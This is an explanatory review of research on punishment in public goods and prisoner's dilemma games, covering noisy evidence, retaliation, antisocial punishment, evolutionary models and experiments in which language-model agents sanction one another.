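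If the aim is deterrence, fines should be heavier when the evidence is doubtful. When half the signals are random, each token withheld lowers a player's average signal by less than half a token, so the fine per token of apparent shortfall must more than double to deter as well as before. In the regressions of Grechenig and colleagues, the link between a low signal and the size of the punishment instead weakened to about a third of its former strength. They conclude that a group should impose the full sanction when it has good evidence and otherwise impose none.

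Players who had contributed at least the group average cut their next contribution by about half a token for each punishment point they received, while free riders raised theirs by about 0.7 tokens. Neither reaction changed significantly with the reliability of the signals, so players seem to have responded in much the same way whether or not the punishment could have been an honest mistake.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested whether more time or heavier fines would help. Their 339 participants played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each player contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and each contributed token returned half a token to every member, so players earned 30 a round if all contributed and 20 if none did. In the noisy version, the public record showed one contribution in ten as a defection, but it always showed defections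 correctly. Each token spent on a fine took three tokens from the punished player when fines were ordinary and six when they were severe.

| | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, 10% error | Earnings, accurate record | Earnings, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary fines | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Severe fines | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

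With errors and ordinary fines, players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Whether they earned significantly less than groups without fines depends on the statistical test. Severe fines brought contributions back up, but their cost cancelled most of the benefit, and earnings were not significantly higher than without fines.

The ordinary fines were too light to cancel the gain from defecting. On average, players whose record showed a defection lost at most 6.7 tokens to fines, and those whose record showed a contribution lost 1.2. Allowing for wrong records, real defectors lost about 4.9 tokens more than contributors, about half of the 10 they gained by defecting.

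Raising the fine may not always make up for poor detection. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, people could take from another player, and an onlooker could punish them on uncertain evidence. Potential takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) similarly found that sanctions did not raise cooperation in a public goods game when they were rarely enforced. For people who respond this way, better evidence will deter more than a heavier fine. The onlookers in Baumann and Friehe's experiment, who had no stake in the outcome, took the quality of the evidence into account. In the experiment of Grechenig and colleagues, players who did have a stake punished on poor evidence.

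### How one mistake becomes a feud

Mistakes do more damage when the person punished hits back. The simplest case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players who both use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Suppose A defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
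| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

The players keep taking turns to defect until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. Over a long game with rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of the time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half taking turns to defect. Each therefore earns half of what steady cooperation would bring, however rare the mistakes are.

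Counter-punishment, or punishing someone for having punished, leaves both sides worse off, whereas defecting in return saves the retaliator something. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish each other and then let those who had been punished retaliate. Players avenged about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

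An earlier draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports results for fixed groups of four over ten rounds. Players contributed an average of 3.5 of their 20 tokens without punishment, 8.4 when they could both punish and retaliate, and 14.8 in three comparison groups that could punish but not retaliate. Counter-punishment therefore removed more than half of the increase from punishment, and contributions with it had fallen to 2.7 by the last round. In one group, three members gave all 20 tokens in most rounds while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three punished little and cut their own contributions substantially from the seventh round.

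Revenge adds to the cost of punishing. In the running example, five points cost the punisher 5 tokens. If a quarter of defectors retaliate with five points, the punisher loses another 3.75 tokens on average. Contributors who leave the punishing to others don't face this risk, so the threat of revenge worsens second-order free-riding.

Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation only if people can't work out who punished them, and they may wait for a safe moment to hit back. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, an experiment with 96 participants, punishment rose in the last round of the later periods, when players could guess that nobody would punish them in return. Ten participants accounted for this rise, and they were partly avenging punishments from several rounds earlier.

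Counter-punishment doesn't always destroy cooperation. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, 192 students in Valencia played 30 rounds in fixed groups and could trace each other's behaviour throughout. Contributions and earnings were higher when members could communicate, whether or not they could counter-punish.

### Do punishers come out ahead?

The best-known evidence against punishment comes from *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), in which 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. Each game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Players could cooperate, paying 1 to give the partner 2 (or 3 in another version), or defect, taking 1 from the partner. In some sessions, they could also punish, paying 1 to take 4 from the partner.

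The option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21 to 52 per cent in the first version of the game and from 43 to 60 per cent in the second, but it did not raise average earnings. The highest earners rarely punished and instead answered defection with defection. The top five earners in the first version never punished. In one game, a player punished a defector, who punished back, and after six rounds the two had lost 20 and 14 units. In another, a player kept cooperating while the partner defected twice, and the partner then cooperated.

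Punishment was a poor option in this game because defecting already hurt the partner. Punishing instead of defecting left a player 2 units worse off (losing 1 rather than gaining 1) and took only 3 more from the partner (4 rather than 1). In a four-player public goods game, withholding a contribution also hurts the cooperators, so a fine has the advantage of hurting only the offender.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton argued in 2008 that such experiments were too short. They had 207 people play a public goods game in fixed groups of three, for either ten or 50 rounds. In the short game, players who could punish earned 4.7 tokens less per round than those who could not, but in the long game they earned about 3 tokens more (Yong, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, 2008). Players who knew they had 50 rounds ahead contributed more and punished more lightly from the start. According to a University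 of Nottingham press release, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the possibility of punishment alone was enough over a long game, so players seldom had to use it.

But players in that experiment could not identify their punishers or take revenge on them. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) compared three sets of ten groups over 30 rounds. In the first 15 rounds, all three sets earned about 23.5 tokens per player per round. In the last 15, groups without punishment earned 22.7, and groups with one anonymous chance to punish per round earned 27.7. Groups that could punish any number of times per round, knowing who had punished whom, earned 24.3, which was not significantly more than groups without punishment. Contributions were similar in both sets of groups that could punish, but feuds between some players in the last set kept spending on punishment from falling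 over time.

With only ten groups per condition, the study could not establish a difference between the two kinds of punishment either. Punishment does not always raise earnings, even in a long game without revenge or errors. Ambrus and Greiner's players had 50 rounds and an accurate record, but ordinary fines did not significantly raise their earnings.

### Ways to forgive, and what they require

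Tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes if it sometimes ignores a defection. This variant is called generous tit-for-tat. In the donation game, suppose a player forgives a refusal with probability *g*. A partner who refuses to help saves *c* and loses the benefit *b* in the next round with probability 1 − *g*. Refusing doesn't pay as long as

*c* < (1 − *g*) × *b*, so *g* can be at most 1 − *c*/*b*.

This is the same limit as for Generous Scoring, so with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a player can again forgive up to 80 per cent of refusals. At that rate, one accidental refusal leads to an average of only 0.25 further refusals, whereas under plain tit-for-tat the refusals continue until the next mistake. A player should stay a little below the limit, because at the limit refusing gives the same payoff as helping.

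The limit also falls if the game may end soon. If the game continues with probability *δ*, the limit is 1 − *c*/(*δb*). In the experiment of Dreber and colleagues, *δ* was 3/4, and a player who cooperated instead of defecting gave up 2 units and left the partner 3 units better off in one version and 4 in the other. The limit is therefore 11 per cent in the first version and 33 per cent in the second.

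A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistakes. If A defects by accident and B defects in return, A keeps cooperating, and cooperation resumes after one retaliation. This works only if A knows it has done something wrong. If B mistakes A's cooperation for defection, A regards B's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, and the two keep taking turns defecting. A shared record can help, because the accused can see why others are punishing them. In Ambrus and Greiner's noisy groups, fines discouraged contributors, but about two thirds less when the public record had wrongly shown them as defectors.

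Graduated fines start low and rise if a member offends again. In a stricter version, the group fines a member only after a repeated offence. The table applies three schedules to the running example, with the original error rates. The heavier fine applies when the group also accused the same member in the previous round.

| Fine for a first accusation / a repeated one | Average fine on a contributor per round | Net result of defecting every round | Net result of defecting every other round |
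|---|---|---|---|
| 18 / 18 | 1.80 | −2.4 per defection | −2.4 per defection |
| 3 / 18 | 0.45 | −2.4 per defection | +7.2 per defection |
| 0 / 18 | 0.18 | −2.4 per defection | +9.1 per defection |

Because a contributor is seldom accused twice in a row, both lenient schedules reduce innocent agents' losses by at least three quarters and still deter agents that always defect. But an agent that defects every other round escapes most of the heavier fines. Counting accusations over a longer period would catch it, but would also delay the fine. The group also needs to recognise members from one round to the next, and errors must be independent. If a faulty sensor always misreads the same contributor, that contributor will soon look like a habitual offender.

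Some evidence from people favours starting with light punishment. The review *Punishment* notes that defectors sometimes respond to light punishment but not to harsh punishment. It adds that most studies in which punishment raises cooperation do not let the targets retaliate. The lightest possible response is a warning or appeal without a fine, but evidence on whether words are enough is mixed. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) found that a simple appeal to players' goodwill could achieve high cooperation over many rounds. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* bases that conclusion on games of 40 rounds, long enough for players to learn that disapproval alone has no material consequences.

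### Punishing together

Punishers can also wait until enough others will join them. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, agents first signal, at a small cost, that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled too. Punishing costs each agent less when more take part, and an agent that finds too few partners loses only the cost of the signal. These punishers can spread even when they are rare at first. In the running example, three members who buy two points each impose the fine of 18 for 2 tokens apiece, and a defector who wants revenge has to divide it among three people.

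Joint punishment also reduces mistakes, provided the members observe independently. If a fine requires accusations from two of the other three, the group catches 97.2 per cent of defectors and wrongly accuses 2.8 per cent of contributors. A fine of 15 is then enough to deter defection, and a contributor loses an average of only 0.42 tokens a round. If all members rely on the same faulty record, requiring two accusers does not reduce mistakes. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) compared majority voting on punishment with individual punishment. Voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings, with and without observation errors, mainly because it curbed the deliberate punishment of cooperators.

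Giving one member the sole right to punish is less promising. Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that this ended the punishment of cooperators but did not raise cooperation. A single punisher can rely only on its own observations.

When a group knows its total contributions but can't easily observe individual ones, it can fine everybody whenever the total falls short. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) studies groups that can commit to such a rule. In the running example, fining every member more than 12 tokens would deter anyone from defecting alone, with no risk of misidentifying the defector. But once one member defects anyway, the others pay the fine whatever they do, so it no longer gives them a reason to contribute.

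### What false accusations do to a learner

Several of the best-known simulations of learning agents leave out false accusations. In Axelrod's simulation, defectors can escape notice, but nobody fines an agent for a defection it did not commit. In Köster and colleagues' experiment, the marks on violators are always correct. Smit and Santos included errors in actions and judgments, but at a rate of only 1 per cent each, and everyone saw the same reputations.

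A fine that deters on average may still fail with a learner, as the running example shows. The reinforcement learner from earlier moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new reward. With a 10 per cent error rate and a fine of 18, contributing earns 30.2 tokens on average and defecting 27.8. Suppose the learner starts with correct estimates and always chooses the action with the higher one. A false accusation leaves it with 14 tokens for the round and lowers its estimate for contributing to 28.6. A second one in the next round lowers the estimate to 27.1, and the learner switches to defecting. It then takes at least five punished defections before contributing looks better again. Two false accusations in a row occur about once every 110 rounds.

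A fine of 30 would widen the gap between the two averages to 12 tokens, so the learner would switch only after six false accusations in a row. But it would raise each member's average loss from mistakes from 2.4 to 4 tokens a round, a third of the gain from cooperating. Slower learning also protects against chance accusations. With a fine of 18, a learner that moved its estimates by a fiftieth each time would defect only after eight false accusations in a row. But it would also learn more slowly from deserved fines. In the earlier example with perfect observation, a defector would need 80 fines instead of 16 before contributing looked better, and the punishers would have to pay for all of them.

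## Punishment of cooperators

Players sometimes fine contributors even when everyone can see that they contributed. This is called antisocial punishment, and it differs from mistaken punishment because the punisher knows that the target cooperated. It overlaps with retaliation when a free rider fines a contributor in return for an earlier fine. But the two are distinct, because a player can also retaliate against another free rider, or fine a generous contributor who has never punished anybody.

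When players fine contributors only by mistake, a heavier fine can still make defecting less profitable than contributing. If players deliberately fine contributors as heavily as defectors, a heavier fine cannot help, because both lose the same amount.

### Students in 16 cities

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the game from the running example. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Players saw each other's contributions, but not who had punished them.

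Herrmann and colleagues counted a punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher, so their measure includes cases where neither player had contributed anything. The table lists the cities from most to least antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
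| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
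| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

The cities differed only slightly in how heavily players punished those who gave less than they did, but greatly in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of those who gave as much or more. In some cities, players punished these contributors as heavily as they punished free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions in the rounds with punishment (rank correlation −0.90). A general unwillingness to contribute doesn't explain this, since students in Muscat gave twice as much as those in Melbourne when there was no punishment.

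Fines also worked less well where players punished cooperators. Low contributors in those cities raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received, perhaps because giving more would not have protected them. Within the same city, groups that punished cooperators more also contributed less. Each extra point against cooperators was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens in later rounds, and each extra point against free riders with about 0.5 more. However, players in the cities where cooperators were later punished most had already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been fined. Some of the difference between cities therefore probably came from what the students expected of each other when they arrived.

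Revenge is one likely motive, since players who had just been fined punished cooperators more, significantly so in seven cities. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest a wish to get ahead of others, resentment of players whose generosity makes others look bad, and dislike of anyone who deviates from the group. Some players may have been trying to raise contributions, since in most cities targets who had given more received less antisocial punishment.

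Herrmann and colleagues used two national measures to explain the differences between cities. The first, the strength of civic norms, comes from surveys of how justifiable people find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second is a rule-of-law index covering areas such as the courts, the police and contract enforcement. Antisocial punishment was heavier where civic norms were weaker and where the rule of law was weaker, even when the analysis included both measures. Punishment of free riders was heavier where civic norms were stronger, but it was not significantly related to the rule of law.

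Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and police and is a poor substitute for them. The number of students makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The 16 cities lie in only 15 countries, and the statistical tests treated each group of four as an independent case, which probably exaggerates how reliably a national measure predicts behaviour. Antisocial punishment also varied with other national characteristics, such as how individualistic a society is.

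The effect of punishment also depends on the type of public good. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found the same harm in southern Europe in an ordinary public goods game. But when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, players punished less, and punishment raised contributions substantially.

### Letting any agent punish any other

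Most of the evolutionary models described so far allow agents to punish defectors but not cooperators. In 2011 David Rand and Martin Nowak removed this restriction from the optional public goods game, so that cooperators, defectors and agents who opted out (loners) could all punish one another. Natural selection then no longer favoured cooperation.

In the game of Hauert and colleagues, agents who punish defectors gain a foothold when groups are small and most agents are loners, who stand aside. If two of the five agents drawn take part and both contribute, each earns 2, compared with 1 for standing aside. But if the three loners take more than 1 in total from each contributor, contributing earns less than standing aside and cooperation can't restart.

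When nobody contributes, a loner's willingness to fine contributors does not lower its payoff, so this trait can spread by drift. Drift also removes punishers of defectors once there are no defectors left, and both effects work against cooperation.

*Leaving the loners alone* (García and Traulsen, 2012) found that selection could favour cooperation again even if defectors could punish cooperators, as long as loners could not. The outcome therefore depends on whether agents who have left a group can still punish its members, which someone who has quit a file-sharing network, for example, usually can't do.

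Punishment funds can also target contributors. In García and Traulsen (2019), *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, agents could pay into a fund that fined defectors, an antisocial fund that fined contributors, both or neither. When agents could not see which funds existed, adding the antisocial fund reduced cooperation by about six percentage points. Supporters of the antisocial fund never became common, but they displaced contributors who paid into neither fund, and ordinary defectors then displaced those supporters.

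### When others know who punishes

Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, propose that agents punish defectors but not cooperators when others can learn how they punish. Their model is a donation game in which the donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 4, and the recipient can then pay 1 to reduce the donor's payoff by 3. Recipients punish only donors who refuse to help, only donors who help, all donors or no donors. With probability λ, the donor knows in advance which kind of recipient it faces.

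Some donors always help and some never do. The rest are opportunists, who help recipients they know will punish a refusal and refuse those they know will not. Opportunists differ only in what they do when they know nothing about the recipient. The table shows a recipient's average payoff when λ is 30 per cent.

| Recipient punishes | Donors never help | Opportunists who refuse strangers | Opportunists who help strangers |
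|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Those who refuse | −1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Those who help | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Everybody | −1 | −1 | 1.8 |

Suppose that nobody helps and nobody punishes refusals. Opportunists then earn the same as donors who never help, so they can become common by drift. Once they are common, a recipient who punishes refusals gets help worth 4 from each of the 30 per cent of donors who know about it, and pays 1 to punish each of the other 70 per cent. The recipient earns 0.5 on average, while other recipients earn nothing or less. As such recipients spread, donors who know nothing about their recipient do better by helping at a cost of 1 than by risking a fine of 3. Recipients who punish helpers then fall behind, because informed donors have no reason to help them and fining the uninformed donors who do help costs them money.

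In general, punishing refusals pays in a large population if

λ × *b* > (1 − λ) × γ, or λ > γ/(γ + *b*),

where *b* is the value of help and γ is the cost of punishing. Here the threshold is 20 per cent. With 80 agents who always copy higher earners, the population ended up entirely uncooperative when λ was just below the threshold, and was cooperative about 90 per cent of the time when it was just above. Cooperation can still break down, but only after two unlikely steps of drift. Donors have to stop paying attention to how recipients punish, and recipients then have to stop punishing.

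The result held when 10 per cent of the reputations that donors relied on were wrong. If defectors always retaliated, so that punishers lost as much as the defectors they punished, the threshold rose to about 40 per cent.

Larger groups need more information. Hilbe and Traulsen find that the threshold is *m*γ/(*rc* + *m*γ) for *m* players, a multiplier *r* and a contribution *c*. In the running example, with five points spent on each defector, it is 20/52, or 38 per cent. In a group of eight with the same multiplier, defecting gains 16 tokens, so punishers need to spend six points on each defector and the threshold is 60 per cent. Players also have to know how everyone else in the group punishes, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

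This may help to explain antisocial punishment in the laboratory, where players usually can't build a reputation for punishing. But the students in Boston were just as anonymous as those in Muscat, so anonymity can at most make antisocial punishment possible. Hilbe and Traulsen also studied spite, the punishment of everybody. Spite spreads only if the target's loss from a fine is greater than the punisher's cost multiplied by the number of other agents in the population. The punisher usually pays one unit to take away three, so the population would have to be smaller than four.

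Visible funds have a similar effect. In the second part of their study, García and Traulsen let agents see which funds existed before deciding whether to contribute. A single supporter was enough to set up a fund. Supporters of the fund against defectors earned 1.3 each, because they received 2 from the public good after their contribution and paid 0.7 into the fund. Opportunists, who contributed only if this fund existed, earned 2 when at least one of the other four players supported it and nothing otherwise. The two kinds earn the same when

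2 × (1 − *x*⁴) = 1.3,

where *x* is the share of opportunists, which gives 77 per cent. The other 23 per cent support the fund, and they are enough for it to exist in 73 per cent of groups. Second-order free-riding does no further harm, because the fewer supporters there are, the more each one gains by supporting the fund. Nor can an antisocial fund take hold. Its lone supporter would save the contribution of 1 by defecting, but the other fund would fine it at least 1.5.

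Software agents could have such records more easily than people, since a platform can log every sanction and show the log to anyone. The agents would need lasting identities so that each record stays with the agent that earned it. They would also have to take the records into account, which logging alone doesn't ensure. Dasgupta and Musolesi's reinforcement learners had public reputations that rose when they punished defectors, yet they didn't learn to punish when it lowered their reward. Hilbe and Traulsen's opportunists respond correctly to a punisher's reputation as soon as they learn it, because that response is built into the model.

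Agents in the model also cannot bluff by passing for strict punishers and then not punishing, because errors in reputation occur at random. A public log would expose such a bluff, but a defector could also use it to find out whom to retaliate against.

### Free riders among the antisocial punishers

Antisocial punishers are vulnerable to second-order free-riding as well. A defector who fines contributors pays for it, while a defector next to them does not. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, studied this on the same kind of grid as Helbing and colleagues, with groups of five. Contributors and defectors each come in two kinds, those who punish the other side and those who don't. If γ is now what an agent would pay to punish all four others in its group, then in each group

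antisocial punisher's payoff = ordinary defector's payoff − γ × (number of contributors in the group)/4.

At a multiplier of 3.8, contributors can survive on the grid without punishment, and antisocial punishers hardly mattered. At 3.0 they can't. When Szolnoki and Perc included only contributors who punish and defectors who punish, the defectors won whatever the fine and the cost. Adding the two kinds that never punish allowed punishing contributors to take over the whole grid for some fines and costs, in four steps:

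1. Almost all contributors die out. The two kinds of defector are left in separate patches and earn the same, because there is nobody to punish.
2. A few punishing contributors survive inside a patch of ordinary defectors and begin to spread, because their fines make defecting there unprofitable.
3. Where this patch borders on antisocial punishers, contributors are close enough for the antisocial punishers to spend on fining them. Ordinary defectors earn more and take over their places.
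4. Punishing contributors follow, taking over from the ordinary defectors. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the remaining defectors disappear too.

A thin layer of ordinary defectors keeps the antisocial punishers away from the contributors. Szolnoki and Perc tested this by placing a large and a small block of punishing contributors among antisocial punishers. The large block had no such layer and shrank, while the small block had one and grew until its members filled the grid.

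A higher cost of punishing can therefore help cooperation, because it weakens antisocial punishers relative to ordinary defectors. When Szolnoki and Perc lowered the cost, the three remaining kinds displaced one another in an endless cycle, and at still lower costs antisocial punishers could take over. If the cost was too high for the size of the fine, defectors took over. On a website where agents can sanction each other with one click, defectors who left the punishing to others would save almost nothing, so this protection would be weak.

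Szolnoki and Perc's mechanism needs agents with a limited number of stable neighbours, and it fails in a population that mixes freely. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, reports that punishment of defectors can evolve in freely mixing populations when a punishment pool is treated as a public resource. Szolnoki and Perc's mechanism also needs a very large population if the agents start in random positions. In one run with 640,000 agents, the punishing contributors nearly died out before a small surviving cluster began to grow. Sensors or robots that deal only with their neighbours might have the right structure, but the experiments with learning agents described so far used between two and 50 agents. A designer could make up for a small population by starting with a protected block of contributors, much as Szolnoki and Perc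 did in their test.

Learners that don't copy each other would not go through these steps. A reinforcement learner gives up antisocial punishment for the same reason it gives up punishing defectors. A built-in motive to punish removes this safeguard. For example, the bonus that Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents could turn accidental early punishment of contributors into a norm.

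## What language-model agents do when they can punish

Reinforcement learners rarely punish unless a designer rewards them for it. Language models can punish without this reward, probably because they have learned from human writing how people treat free riders. Several research teams have studied whether and how models punish by having them play games that economists designed for people.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

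In the best-known of these games, players also choose whether to join a community that allows sanctions. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the human version in 2006. Groups of 12 people played 30 rounds. In each round, every participant joined one of two communities and played the usual public goods game there, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one community, members could spend these to reward or punish each other, and each token spent either added one to the target's earnings or took away three.

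Participants at first preferred the community without sanctions, but by the last round 93 per cent chose the one with them. Its members then contributed an average of 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Because the experiment had only 84 participants, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Only 64 per cent of participants in Oxford chose sanctions in the last round, and the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more in Oxford or Warsaw.

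The earnings also show how much people punished. Rewards only move tokens between members, while each token spent on punishment destroys four (one from the punisher and three from the target). A community's average earnings per member are therefore

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (average number of punishment tokens spent).

In the last round, contributions of 19.3 would have earned the original participants 51.6 tokens without any punishment. They earned 51.4, so they spent only about one punishment token for every 20 members, and by then punishment was almost purely a threat.

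In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played the same game for 15 rounds. Agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous data about everyone, and could not send messages. Four of the models were conventional, and the others were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini played only one each. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the published averages.

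| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings | Punishment tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% at the end | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
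| o3-mini, high (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 0.9 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns. The conventional models cooperated more over time. Agents running on o1-mini left the sanctioning community and stopped contributing. o3-mini on its low and medium settings kept contributing around ten tokens, while o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting swung between cooperating and defecting. The conventional models cited cooperation in 92 per cent of their explanations for their contributions, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini. In another 28 per cent, o1-mini openly gave free-riding as its reason.

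Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not bring cooperation and may undermine it. All their reasoning models came from OpenAI, so their result may partly reflect how one company trained its models. High contributions did not always lead to high earnings. When nobody in a group contributes or punishes, each member earns 40 tokens. GPT-4o-mini earned only 1.4 tokens more than that, although 83 per cent of its contributions were 15 tokens or more. On its high setting, o3-mini contributed well over half its tokens and earned fewer than 40.

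### Rewards instead of fines

Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. If the published ratio counts tokens, Llama agents used roughly 18 of their 20 sanctioning tokens for rewards in every round.

Rewards can enforce a rule, but they leave an incentive for second-order free-riding even when everybody contributes. In a community of seven, an agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 15.4, so contributing is worthwhile only if contributors receive at least 15.4 more tokens in rewards than a free rider does. When everybody contributes and rewards the others, the rewards cancel out, but an agent that contributes and stops rewarding others keeps 15.4 tokens a round. Under peer punishment, an agent would save nothing by refusing to punish once everybody contributed.

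The averages also narrow down whom the agents punished. Agents running on conventional models never contributed five tokens or fewer, so they only punished agents that had contributed more than a quarter of their tokens. In the Llama groups, only 8 per cent of contributions were below 15, but the seven agents together spent nearly eight punishment tokens a round. If they had punished only contributions below 15, they would have spent about 14 tokens on each, when six are enough to make even contributing nothing unprofitable. The agents must have punished small shortfalls very heavily or punished high contributors too.

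The cooperative models mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment in 31 per cent of the explanations they gave for their sanctions. The game gave players new labels every round, so nobody could have traced a punisher.

### Punishing as an outsider

Models punish much more readily as onlookers with no stake in a shared pot. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents with 1,017 people in a one-round third-party punishment game. One player divided 30 points between themselves and a receiver. The onlooker had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

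People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as the price rose. The models came closer to an all-or-nothing rule, with punishment jumping between an equal split and one of 16 to 14, then staying high up to 20 to 10. The price affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5, one of the older models, punished more when the price was higher. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to the price than the conventional ones and came closer to human behaviour. Even so, the odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds. In the public goods game, agents on the same model had reached at most a middling level of cooperation.

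The most likely explanation is that an onlooker in a one-round game only has to judge whether a split is fair, and a rule such as "punish anything unequal" is enough for that. In a public goods game, an agent must also work out whether its punishment will change what others contribute later.

Liu and colleagues also found that participants who had to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before deciding punished more than those who did not. This was true of both people and models. The effect was about as large in o3-mini as in people and larger in the other three models. The result shows that producing the text of these ratings changes a model's next decision, but it does not show that the models feel anything.

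### Fines that do not raise contributions

Two studies from 2026 tested whether being able to punish makes groups of models cooperate more. Both used the game from the running example, with fixed groups of four playing ten rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran it on six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table gives average contributions in the final round. The last column shows how much more punishment agents received for each extra token they contributed, so a positive number means agents punished high contributors more.

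| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | – |

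Only the largest model punished low contributors more than high contributors. Three of the others punished generous agents, much as students did in some of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. The models' punishments did not look like revenge, which is often why people punish cooperators. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the models that punished generous agents did so from the first round, before anyone could have had a grievance. Teo warns that the targeting pattern was unstable and that the program recorded zero punishment when it could not read a reply.

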